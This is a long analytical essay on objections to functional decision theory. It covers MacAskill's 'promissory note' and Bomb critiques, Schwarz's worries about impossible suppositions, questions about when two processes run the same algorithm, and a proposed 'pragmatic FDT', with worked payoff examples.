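FDT's supporters also disagree about how it relates to similar theories. Dai has called FDT MIRI's "variant of UDT", which makes it a member of the UDT family, whereas Bensinger had described FDT as the wider category. LessWrong users have also distinguished FDT from logical decision theory (LDT) in different ways. Some use "LDT" for a class of theories and "FDT" for one member of it. Others use "LDT" for the finished theory, with a full account of logical counterfactuals, and "FDT" for an incomplete version that takes the logical consequences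 of each choice from the description of the problem.

Someone who wants to program the theory has to choose a version. Commenting on Rice's post more than six years later, Alex Flint shared Python implementations of CDT, EDT and what he was "generically calling 'FDT'", which he guessed was really "some particular sub-variant". His code did not yet include observations, so it couldn't represent problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Without observations, a policy is just an act and the agent has nothing to update on, so several of the rival versions become identical. Flint also asked how he might add UDT. Once his agents could observe anything, he would have to choose between those versions.

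Writers have also added modifiers to "FDT". Rice uses "FDT-action" and "FDT-policy", MacDermott and colleagues use "updateful FDT", and a LessWrong commenter has since used "Self-FDT" for a version that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Bensinger gave the accumulation of modifiers on "UDT" as one reason for introducing the name "FDT".

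## The objection that FDT's verdicts cannot be worked out, from 2018

While FDT's supporters discussed what the name covered, some academic philosophers doubted that the theory had enough content to recommend anything. In an interview published in October (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves found it unclear whether FDT and its relatives were a genuine rival to the established theories or only intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

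Schwarz made this objection in detail in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He then published parts of his report.

### Three worries about impossible suppositions

Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities if we suppose that FDT recommended a certain act. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he gives three specific reasons to worry.

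The first comes from mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Mathematicians who argue this way accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If an FDT agent did the same, it would conclude that if it two-boxed, box B would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited mathematicians' ease with unproved conjectures in FDT's favour, whereas Schwarz uses mathematical practice to argue against it. An agent could avoid the contradiction by stopping its reasoning early, but its verdict might then depend on where it stopped.

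Schwarz's second worry is that FDT seems to require incoherent probabilities. An agent that supposes its function has an output other than its actual one is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have that output. The agent would be certain of the premises but not of the conclusion, which ordinary probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility from simpler rules about preference, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

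Demski later replied that logical induction, the method for assigning probabilities to conjectures, doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from known facts. He conceded that researchers had so far used it only to define a conditional closer to EDT's. Incoherence can therefore be avoided, but doing so doesn't produce the conditional FDT needs.

The third worry is how far the change should spread. Suppose FDT gives one output for problem P and another for problem P′. If an agent imagines a different output for P, should it keep the output for P′ the same?

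Schwarz's own example, Procreation, shows why this matters. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed. According to Schwarz, FDT tells him to have children, because if it recommended against having them, he would probably not exist.

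Equation (4) doesn't imply this result. Its input *x* is everything the agent has observed, and father and son have observed different things, so the graph can contain a separate node for each. The son should remain childless if his output can change while his father's stays the same, but he should have children if the two outputs change together. The equation doesn't determine which graph is right.

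### MacAskill's "promissory note"

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) raised the same objection about Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to motivate FDT. FDT takes account of a correlation between an agent's choice and a prediction only if the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's output. This dependence is easy to judge when the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

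But a predictor can work in many other ways. She might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour because she knows the agent will struggle to leave it behind. She doesn't have to be very reliable either, since MacAskill thinks anything better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

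None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything similar. MacAskill thinks that, on the most natural interpretation, FDT treats their predictions as merely statistically correlated with the agent's choice and recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. He thinks the vast majority of possible predictors are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems.

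A supporter of FDT might answer that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's output anyway. MacAskill replies that nobody can tell whether this is true without an account of subjunctive dependence. Until there is one, he argues, what FDT implies is indeterminate even in its core examples, so FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

He also argues that the most plausible way of filling the gap gives the wrong results. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either all of mathematics would be radically different or every mathematical statement would be true, since everything follows from a contradiction. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the nearest world where this sum is different would have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value.

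If FDT used such worlds, it would recommend almost anything an agent in fact did. An agent whose function in fact outputs two-boxing would compare $1,000 in the actual world with nothing in a world without atoms, so FDT would recommend two-boxing. For the same reason, it would recommend one-boxing to an agent whose function outputs one-boxing.

Equation (4) avoids this problem because it changes only F and what is downstream of it in the graph, not the rest of arithmetic and physics. MacAskill's argument is therefore a good reason not to define dependence by nearest worlds, but it doesn't rule out other definitions.

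### The nationality case in numbers

Some figures, which MacAskill does not give, make the example clearer. Suppose there are as many Scots as English people, and that 60% of the Scots and 40% of the English take one box. The predictor fills box B for anyone whose compatriots mostly take one box, so Scots find a full box and the English an empty one. The agent was adopted and doesn't know its nationality.

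Let *d* be the amount by which the output "one-box" raises the chance of a full box, compared with the output "two-box". One-boxing gains *d* × $1,000,000 on average and gives up the $1,000 in box A, so it is the better choice only if *d* is greater than 0.001.

One possible graph has no arrow from F to the prediction. Then *d* is 0 and two-boxing is $1,000 better. Levinstein and Soares treated the predictor who looks at eye colour this way. The graph also fits the published abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which describes subjunctive dependence as a relation between implementations of the same function. A person's nationality doesn't implement their decision function.

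At the other extreme, the prediction could vary with F just as it varies with people's choices in the population. Of those who take one box, 60% are Scots and so have a full box, compared with 40% of those who take two boxes. So *d* is 0.2, and one-boxing is $199,000 better. EDT gives the same result for an agent that doesn't know its nationality.

Demski proposed something in between when he commented on a draft of the critique. Suppose the agent is Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale that helps explain why the agent two-boxes. If the agent's output were different, the other readers of the fairy tale might choose differently too. That would change the statistics the predictor uses, although Demski admits that a 10% shift might not be enough to change her prediction. In this graph, *d* is the probability that the shift would change her prediction.

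| What the graph assumes | Value of *d* | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction doesn't depend on F | 0 | −$1,000 |
| A 0.05% chance that the shift changes the prediction | 0.0005 | −$500 |
| A 1% chance that the shift changes the prediction | 0.01 | $9,000 |
| The prediction follows F as closely as the statistics do | 0.2 | $199,000 |

The same survey of Scottish and English behaviour is compatible with every row. FDT needs a value of *d* to reach a verdict, and neither equation (4) nor the informal description of the theory provides one.

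An agent could spread its confidence over several graphs, as Levinstein and Soares allow. If it considers only the first and last rows, it should one-box when it gives the last row a probability above 0.5%. But FDT doesn't specify this probability, just as it doesn't specify the graph. And if there is no fact about what would change with the output, it is hard to say what the agent is uncertain about.

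A more recent attempt to build such graphs has the same difficulty. *Operationalizing FDT* starts with "an intuitive guess" about the arrows and revises it until it matches the agent's beliefs about which facts are independent of each other. In the nationality case, someone who knows a person's nationality learns nothing more about the prediction from that person's choice. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from nationality to both F and the prediction, which makes *d* zero. It fits equally well if the arrow between nationality and F is reversed, so that F affects the prediction through nationality. The post acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, and suggests that including more variables would usually reveal the right one.

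It also leaves open whether setting F should cut the arrows that lead into F. If it does, an agent using the first of these graphs takes both boxes. If it doesn't, the output "one-box" is still evidence of being Scottish, so the agent takes one box.

### Sudden changes of verdict

The numbers also help with a related objection from MacAskill. He imagines a physical factor, like the lesion, that both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in box B. FDT ignores this correlation and recommends two-boxing. If someone instead inspects the factor and fills the box for those who have it, MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would want to one-box. He can imagine many cases in between, with inspectors who understand more or less of what they are doing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change from one case to the next should reverse the verdict.

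Commenters replied that all theories of choice have sudden switches. One gave the example of a customer choosing between two hotels. If the price of the more expensive one gradually falls, the customer will eventually switch to it.

This reply works if dependence comes in degrees. A traveller switches hotels when the two are equally good value, so the choice matters little at that point. Likewise, if *d* rises gradually from zero, FDT's verdict changes at 0.001, where one-boxing and two-boxing are worth the same. But if a prediction depends on F either completely or not at all, the advantage of one-boxing in the nationality example would jump from −$1,000 to $199,000. FDT therefore needs an account of partial dependence to answer MacAskill this way.

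### Whether CDT has the same gap

Demski's main reply to the "promissory note" charge was that CDT has the same problem. He cited Yudkowsky's observation, in a 2010 paper on TDT, that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He argued that the two theories are equally incomplete in this respect.

The comparison holds for the equations, since Pearl's version of CDT also needs a graph. But in the nationality case, everybody agrees on the causal graph. A person's choice today doesn't cause their nationality or a prediction already based on it, so CDT clearly recommends two-boxing. FDT's verdict is in doubt even when nobody disputes the physical facts.

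People can also test causal claims by experiment, and nobody has described a comparable test for claims about a function's output. Demski acknowledged that causal structure might seem easier to learn, but he wasn't sure that it is. For example, a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on different computers and don't affect each other.

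That is plausible for exact copies. But the robot would be relying on the two always behaving alike, and a shared cause can also make two things vary together. This happens in the smoking lesion problem, where FDT is supposed to ignore the correlation. Demski himself thought that existing methods of testing causes would tend to find such logical structure, but only by "unprincipled accident".

Demski also made a bolder argument: physics is mathematics, so questions about what would have happened physically are ultimately questions about mathematics being different, and CDT can't avoid them. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system by its current state and the rules for how that state changes. To work out what would have happened, one changes the state at a particular moment and applies the same rules from then on. This breaks a law of nature, but it gives a well-defined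 answer without changing any mathematics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

Schwarz had already denied that CDT involves impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function keeps the same output. Schwarz replies that when he considers taking one box, he imagines a scenario where his decision function outputs one-boxing.

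Whether that scenario is possible depends on what "his decision function" means. If it means whichever function he would have in that scenario, the scenario is possible. If it means the particular function he actually has, and that function outputs two-boxing, the scenario is as impossible as any in FDT. The first reading suits CDT, which doesn't need to mention the function. Kocurek suggests the same reading for FDT, so Schwarz's reply doesn't show that FDT must rely on impossible suppositions.

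### Subjective graphs

Demski also compared the missing graph to a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. Bayesians, who use probabilities to represent degrees of belief, already accept that their theory does not completely fix the prior. Logical dependence could be subjective in a similar way, and an agent could then apply FDT without discovering any objective facts about it. Demski added that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

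Evidence tends to reduce disagreements about priors, but not disagreements about dependency graphs. Two people who disagree about whether the predictor favours Scots can watch her fill boxes until they agree. But if they disagree about whether her prediction would have been different had the function produced an output that it can't produce, every box they open is compatible with both opinions.

Subjective graphs would also weaken what Yudkowsky and Soares can say about Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent faces a 99% accurate predictor who doesn't run the agent's exact function. The agent draws no arrow from its output to the prediction, so it takes both boxes. If graphs are subjective, it has applied FDT correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that its graph is wrong, but that requires a standard for what makes a graph correct.

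### Accepting the two-boxing verdict

Several commenters saw no problem with taking both boxes in the nationality case. Demski had suggested this answer before MacAskill published the critique. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the argument for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

The payoffs support the commenters. Scots get $1,000,000 if they take one box and $1,001,000 if they take both, while the English get nothing or $1,000, so two-boxers do better within each nation. One-boxers are richer on average, with $600,000 compared with $401,000, only because more of them are Scots. The smoking lesion problem has the same pattern, and Yudkowsky and Soares never wanted FDT to respond to that pattern. Somebody can consistently take one box when the predictor simulates them and both boxes when the predictor checks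 their passport.

This answer is harder to apply to MacAskill's other examples. A predictor who studies an agent's past choices may be looking at earlier outputs of the same function. One who relies on the agent's favourite colour has a crude model of how the agent chooses. In each case, a supporter of FDT has to decide whether the prediction depends enough on the agent's output to matter.

The 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* extends the objection to predictors who do run simulations. A realistic simulation would use a somewhat different algorithm from the agent's. The post argues that there is no fact about what the simulation's algorithm would have done in the impossible world where the agent's algorithm gave a different output. It concludes that FDT gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem unless the simulation is exact.

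The post considers repairing FDT so that an agent counts a correlation only if it connects the agent's algorithm with another algorithm. The agent could then one-box against an inexact simulation and still smoke in the lesion problem, since a lesion is not an algorithm. But suppose an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion, and makes those who have it both unhealthy and more likely to smoke. The correlation now involves another algorithm, so under the repaired theory the agent should not smoke, even though smoking still does no harm. The agent should also one-box in the nationality case if the predictor used a computer program to look up nationalities. The repair therefore doesn't separate the correlations that FDT should count from those it should ignore.

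### Using an incomplete theory

Demski shared some of MacAskill's concern that FDT would two-box too often. He was willing to treat such cases as requirements for a future account of logical counterfactuals, and he offered some simple formal models as evidence that a good account might exist.

Researchers often develop theories by starting with clear cases and looking for a definition that fits them. But if FDT's supporters choose a definition of dependence because it makes FDT recommend one-boxing, they can't then cite that recommendation as an independent reason to take one box.

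The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, defended FDT more modestly. It agreed that nobody has a precise concept of logical similarity, and that this is a problem for anyone who wants to program FDT into an AI system or fully define the correct act. But it said it would be very surprising if the intuitive concept turned out to be irrelevant. FDT could therefore help people reason more clearly even before the theory is complete.

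With Newcomb's payoffs, an intuitive concept can be enough. Someone who faces a predictor with a detailed model of their reasoning doesn't need the exact value of *d*, only confidence that it is more than 0.001. It is much harder to justify ignoring a correlation by intuition, because that requires confidence that *d* is less than 0.001. The newsletter's defence therefore works best for close copies and detailed simulations. It supports FDT as a guide to thinking about such cases, which is less than the "concrete step-by-step procedure" that Yudkowsky and Soares described.

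### Bomb

MacAskill also argues that FDT gives a clear and terrible recommendation in a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking that box will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which box it would choose. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted "right", and left it empty if she predicted "left". Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

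According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box because if the agent's algorithm had output "left", the simulation would have done so too, the box would have been empty, and the agent would have saved $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill thinks FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility.

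Commenters noticed that the description doesn't specify what the simulation sees. Suppose first that it sees the bomb, so the prediction depends on the agent's output for that observation. Suppose also that the agent would take the left box if it saw that the box was empty. If the agent's output on seeing the bomb is "left", it has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing. If the output is "right", it almost certainly loses $100. By equation (4), the agent should therefore choose "left" unless it considers burning to death worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An agent that would give up any amount of money to avoid such a death should take the right box, even under FDT.

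Now suppose the simulation sees an empty left box. The prediction then depends on what the agent would do with an empty box, not on what it does when it sees the bomb. If the agent would take an empty left box, the bomb is there only when the predictor has made a mistake, so the agent's output on seeing the bomb affects only those cases. FDT therefore recommends paying the $100.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* calls the original case confusing and underspecified, and rewrites it so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box. The post also removes the simulation as unnecessary. It agrees with MacAskill that FDT recommends burning to death.

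Most of FDT's defenders accept this verdict and deny that it is absurd. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Several commenters point out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs too, because the agent is already in town when the payment is due.

Another commenter thinks the example exploits people's difficulty with tiny probabilities. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT would then recommend the left box whenever the predictor's error rate was below one in eleven, a verdict that is still odd but much less shocking.

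Schwarz gives a similar example in which a person can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. He calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

The objection that FDT's verdicts are indeterminate is consistent with the objection that its verdict in Bomb is absurd, because Bomb and the nationality case test different parts of the theory. The nationality case is difficult because it is unclear what depends on the agent's output. Bomb avoids this difficulty because the predictor simulates the agent, and FDT's supporters already agree that all instances of the same function change together. The verdict in Bomb is strange because the agent sees the bomb and doesn't update on it.

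Demski makes the same point when he says that FDT's answer in Bomb doesn't require exotic counterfactuals. Updateless CDT has no logical nodes, but it would also choose the left box if it selected its decision rule before the predictor ran the simulation. Updateful FDT would pay the $100, because it takes the bomb's presence as given. So MacAskill can hold that the standard form of FDT has a definite verdict in Bomb and none in the nationality case. But his conclusion that FDT "in any form" will violate Guaranteed Payoffs is too strong, because updateful FDT doesn't violate it in Bomb.

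Bomb is harder to reconcile with the stronger claims about indeterminacy. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* also uses Bomb against FDT, but argues that FDT gives no verdict when a simulation is inexact. On that view, FDT has a verdict in Bomb only if the simulation is a perfect copy and the predictor's rare errors come from something else, such as a computer fault. MacAskill uses an example of two calculators to argue more generally that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and he applies this even to predictors who simulate the agent. If he is right, FDT has no definite verdict in Bomb either, and he can say only that its verdict is absurd on the interpretation its supporters intend.

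## Whether two processes run the same algorithm, from 2019

An FDT agent would need to know where in the world a function runs, even if it had a complete account of what would follow if the function had a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as holding between implementations of the same function. FDT therefore requires a fact about whether a physical object, such as a predictor's computer, implements a particular function, which is an abstract rule. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no such fact.

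### Two calculators

His example is a pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary one displays 7336 and the foreign one −7336.

If "−" means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But people there may write "−" in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, in which case the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their displays. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor who uses a machine to simulate the agent. FDT recommends one-boxing if the machine's outputs are interpreted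 so that it runs the agent's algorithm, and two-boxing if they are interpreted so that it doesn't.

The calculator example doesn't quite establish this. Applying FDT requires knowing whether the second display would change if the sum were different, and it would change on both interpretations. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a machine that adds and then reverses the sign would show −7337, and so would a machine that writes positive numbers with a minus sign. The one complication is that the foreign calculator might add −6288 to −1048 without working out the original sum. Whether its display would still change then depends on how one arithmetical fact bears on another, which a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to explain anyway.

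Interpretation doesn't affect the payoffs either. Suppose an FDT agent's twin in the prisoner's dilemma runs exactly the same program but has crossed wires, so it does the opposite of what the program returns. An FDT agent who knows this should defect, because the twin will then cooperate. The agent works this out from the physical effects of the twin's output, whatever anyone calls that output.

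### When almost anything counts as a computation

MacAskill's more serious point is that treating a physical object as a computer requires a mapping from its physical states to the states of a program. For example, one range of voltages counts as 1 and another as 0. If any mapping is allowed, nearly every object runs nearly every program.

Consider a program that passes through the states A, B, B, A, and a rock that warms up in the sun:

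| Time | Rock's temperature | State under the first mapping | State under the second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10°C | A | A |
| 2 | 11°C | B | A |
| 3 | 12°C | B | B |
| 4 | 13°C | A | B |

The rock has run the program under the first mapping and a different program under the second. A longer list of temperatures could match a much longer program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general argument of this kind in the 1980s, and philosophers of computation have been looking for the right restriction on mappings ever since.

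In FDT, unrestricted mappings would give the agent's choice imaginary consequences. MacAskill supposes that a process underlying some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm's output were different, the economy would be different too, so an agent that cares about the economy would have to consider this when choosing between two boxes.

The effect could be enormous in either direction. Suppose the agent in fact takes one box. One mapping might pair "two-box" with an economy $1 trillion larger than the real one, and another might pair it with a depression. Both pair "one-box" with the real economy, so both fit everything that ever happens.

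Yudkowsky and Soares exclude coincidences, but their example of human and alien calculators means they can't dismiss the economy just because it isn't connected to the agent. A better reason is that the alien calculator would also have given the right answer to other sums. The first mapping for the rock covers only the four temperatures the rock went through, so it doesn't imply anything about what the rock would have done if the program had started in state B.

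One can therefore require a mapping to cover inputs and states that never occurred. The philosopher David Chalmers, who describes a computation as a set of separate components that change according to rules, also requires the physical system to have a distinct part for each component, and those parts must be ones that would follow the rules from any starting state. A rock fails this test. A commenter on one of FDT's critics argued in 2026 that an economy would implement a human decision process by this test only if it contained something like a full simulation of a brain. The commenter was willing to accept that a person's choice would then make a difference to the economy.

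Chalmers's approach makes it much more plausible that there are facts about implementation. It helps less in deciding which of those facts matter for FDT, because a system that implements a detailed computation also implements many simpler ones. A person choosing a box might simultaneously be implementing "take the option with the higher expected value", "do what my teacher recommended" and a very long algorithm that describes their neurons. A different set of systems implements each of these algorithms.

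### Relabelling

Commenters on the 2019 critique had a simpler answer to the calculator example. One of them called the two calculators "clearly isomorphic" and thought this made it unnecessary to ask whether they run the same algorithm. Two functions *f* and *g* are isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ of their inputs and outputs such that

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x*. In words, relabelling the input and then applying *g* gives the same result as applying *f* and then relabelling the output. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The commenter's other example is a simulation that answers in French, so that "deux boîtes" corresponds to the agent's "two-box".

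This deals with differences of notation, including MacAskill's minus signs, but it is far too permissive when the functions are small. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has one relevant input and two possible outputs, and a light switch also has two positions. If the agent takes one box and the switch is up, one can relabel "one-box" as "up" and "two-box" as "down", and the formula holds. Every light switch is then isomorphic to the agent's function on that input. Requiring a match across many inputs would exclude the switches, but it would also exclude a predictor who could forecast the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and nothing else.

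### Letting the problem choose the interpretation

The same commenter also replied to this kind of worry by arguing that differences in weight, power use and speed between an agent and its simulation would matter only if the contents of the box depended on them. Since the contents don't, one can ignore the differences and use the interpretation that is "relevant to the problem at hand".

People do seem to reason this way about Newcomb's problem, and it gives the expected answer when the predictor has a faithful simulation. But it doesn't explain why the economy is irrelevant. "Relevant" has to mean something like "part of how the prediction comes about" rather than just "affects what the agent gets", because the economy does that too. The description of the problem then determines which processes count.

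This makes FDT's verdicts depend on how one describes the agent's algorithm. Suppose a predictor has a rough model that captures how the agent weighs sums of money but none of its other reasoning. One accurate description of the agent's algorithm is "compare the expected sums and take the larger". The model runs that algorithm, so the agent should one-box. Another accurate description includes everything that goes on in the agent's head. The model doesn't run that algorithm, so an agent that counts only exact matches should two-box.

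### Facts that other theories need

Demski accepts that FDT needs a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He replies to MacAskill that he needs such facts anyway, for example to reason about his own place in the world. He also thinks that anyone who denies such facts has to give up computational theories of mind, on which having a mind means running the right computation. On such a theory, whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, and it would be strange if that depended on how an observer labels its neurons.

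If Demski is right, this reply would make FDT more definite, because the facts about implementation would be the same under every description. But it doesn't work against someone who rejects computational theories of mind. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, for instance, stipulates that a predictor's simulation isn't conscious.

A computational theory of mind might also need less from an account of computation than FDT does. It has to classify systems by whether they are in pain, and two people can both be in pain while making different choices. FDT requires a fact about whether two systems share the function that produces a particular choice. So there could be a fact about which systems have minds but none about how finely to describe a decision. Demski himself agrees with MacAskill that most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run very many algorithms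 at once. He considers this one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account.

### Algorithms that are only similar

Exact copies are the easiest case for FDT, but people never meet exact copies of themselves. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published on 29 June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog concentrates on the harder cases, asking whether a change in one person's algorithm would also change their brother's, or whether a change in the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 would change Claude Opus 4.7.

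Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT needs a measure of similarity that meets two conditions. It must exclude features that have nothing to do with the decision, such as whether two people make similar jokes. It also can't simply be the correlation between the two agents' choices, because FDT is supposed to ignore some correlations, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that anything is left for the measure to depend on.

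Computer science can help answer this question. Quicksort and bubble sort use different methods to put a list in order, but one can prove that they always return the same list. A commenter on the essay adds that a quicksort program that makes a small mistake once in a hundred runs is still very similar to bubble sort.

Another commenter replied that no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function. This well-known result limits what an agent can find out. If FDT only required two programs to compute the same function, its verdict could be definite even when nobody could work it out. The commenter's more damaging objection is that FDT also has to handle programs that do not always give the same output and do not use each other as a component, and provable equality does not help with those.

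A third suggestion is that two processes are connected if learning the output of one helps an agent deduce the output of the other. Suppose an agent's program is written in C, and its twin's is written in a version of C that swaps capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what the program does. If it assumes that its own program cooperates, it can therefore deduce that its twin's does too, without deciding whether they are "the same algorithm". However, there is usually no such proof for a brother or a rough model.

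Game theorists have studied a related question by letting players submit programs that can read each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, programs cooperate if their code is identical, so renaming a variable could end the cooperation. Later versions allow programs with different code to cooperate. These results are precise because the players, unlike a human predictor, are pieces of text.

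### Two predictors who always agree

The Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives another argument that similarity of algorithms shouldn't matter. In its example, a gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The first box contains $3,000 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the second box contains $1,000. One predictor checks for the gene. Another simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy, and her simulation is wrong in exactly the cases where the gene and the choice don't match, so the two predictors always agree.

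According to the essay, FDT recommends two-boxing against the first predictor and one-boxing against the second. Bentham's Bulldog finds this implausible and proposes a principle called Equivalent Predictions: if two methods always give the same predictions, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used.

Several readers pointed out that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in both cases. If an agent with the gene two-boxes, its choice matches the gene, so the simulation is right and predicts two-boxing. If it one-boxes, its choice doesn't match, so the simulation is wrong and again predicts two-boxing. The first box is empty either way, so the agent gets $1,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing. For an agent without the gene, the first box is always full, so two-boxing pays $4,000 and one-boxing pays $3,000.

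This answer assumes that the simulation would still have matched the gene if the agent had chosen differently. If the two methods merely happen to agree in every actual case, the simulation might have changed with the agent's choice while the gene stayed the same. FDT would then treat the predictors differently, which violates Equivalent Predictions. A supporter of FDT would have to reject that principle, and could say that the two methods are not equivalent because they could have given different predictions.

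The essay also describes a "somewhat strange paradox". An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to it up to now, and who defects. If they run different algorithms, the agent should defect. But if it defects, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate, and if it cooperates, they seem to be running different ones.

The loop arises only if the two processes' choices on this occasion determine whether they run the same algorithm. It disappears if sameness depends on how they are built and what they would do with various inputs, because that is settled before either chooses. If both are deterministic, built alike and given the same inputs, they can't choose differently. The paradox is a good reason not to define sameness by matching outputs, but it doesn't show that every definition fails.

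### Pragmatic FDT

On 3 July 2026, four days after the essay appeared, a LessWrong post proposed a version of the theory called pragmatic FDT, or p-FDT. It gives up on saying when two algorithms are the same in an abstract sense, and it also avoids any theory of logical counterfactuals. The agent acts on an equivalence only if it can actually construct one. It decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and the expected utility of that act. This is the baseline.
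2. It searches for "likely-true" isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each isomorphism φ, it looks for the best rule *f* from inputs to outputs, assuming that adopting *f* also makes the other process follow the relabelled rule φ∘*f*∘φ⁻¹. It weights this by the probability that φ is correct. If φ is wrong, the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. An isomorphism is "exploitable" if its best rule has a higher expected utility than the baseline. The agent adopts the best exploitable one, or follows CDT if there are none.

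The relabelling can group many physical states together, so that every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input. It can also be partial. Against a near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough to know that both players will make the same choice.

The agent looks for isomorphisms with ordinary methods. It can recognise copies of itself, compare pieces of code, or test a process on many inputs to find one where the process and the agent diverge. If a predictor claims a good record, the agent can check it, including with randomised trials. This approach excludes the economy because nobody has found an isomorphism between a person's decisions and the economy that the person could use.

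Now apply this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who simulates the agent. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the simulation matches its own decision process, and would otherwise give box B a 50% chance of being full. CDT's baseline is to take both boxes, worth $501,000. Under the isomorphism, the rule "take one box" is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $995,000.

This is more than the baseline, so the agent takes one box.

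If the predictor goes by nationality instead, the agent takes both boxes. The isomorphism would have to connect the agent's choice with its nationality, and no test would ever show somebody's nationality changing with their choice. The agent finds nothing to exploit, so it follows CDT. This gives a clear answer in a case where equation (4) gave none without a graph.

However, the verdict depends on the words "likely-true". If the agent gave the nationality isomorphism even a 1% chance of being correct and included it in step 3, one-boxing would be worth $505,000 and the agent would take one box. The search in step 2 has to discard such candidates before the agent calculates anything, and the proposal doesn't specify how likely a candidate must be to be kept.

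p-FDT still uses some counterfactuals. In step 3, the agent supposes that another process would have followed whatever rule the agent adopted, including rules the agent won't adopt. According to the proposal, this is comparable to the "do" operation, and a predictor could exploit it, for example by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best rule.

### A version of FDT or a different theory

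As stated, p-FDT is a different theory because it compares each isomorphism with a baseline calculated using CDT. Levinstein and Soares's example Death on Olympus shows the difference. In it, an FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets $500. Suppose Death made the prediction with a perfect simulation.

A p-FDT agent starts with the baseline. Whatever it believes about where Death is, it must give at least one of the two cities no more than a 50% chance of containing Death. Escaping Death there is worth $1,000, so CDT values going there at $500 or more. The isomorphism's best rule is to climb Olympus, which is worth exactly $500. That never beats the baseline, so the isomorphism isn't exploitable. The agent therefore goes to a city, finds Death there and gets nothing.

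The same failure can occur in Newcomb's problem. An agent that is almost certain it will one-box against a nearly perfect predictor is also almost certain that box B is full. Under CDT, the agent then values taking both boxes at nearly $1,001,000, more than the $1,000,000 it could get by one-boxing, so it abandons its plan to one-box.

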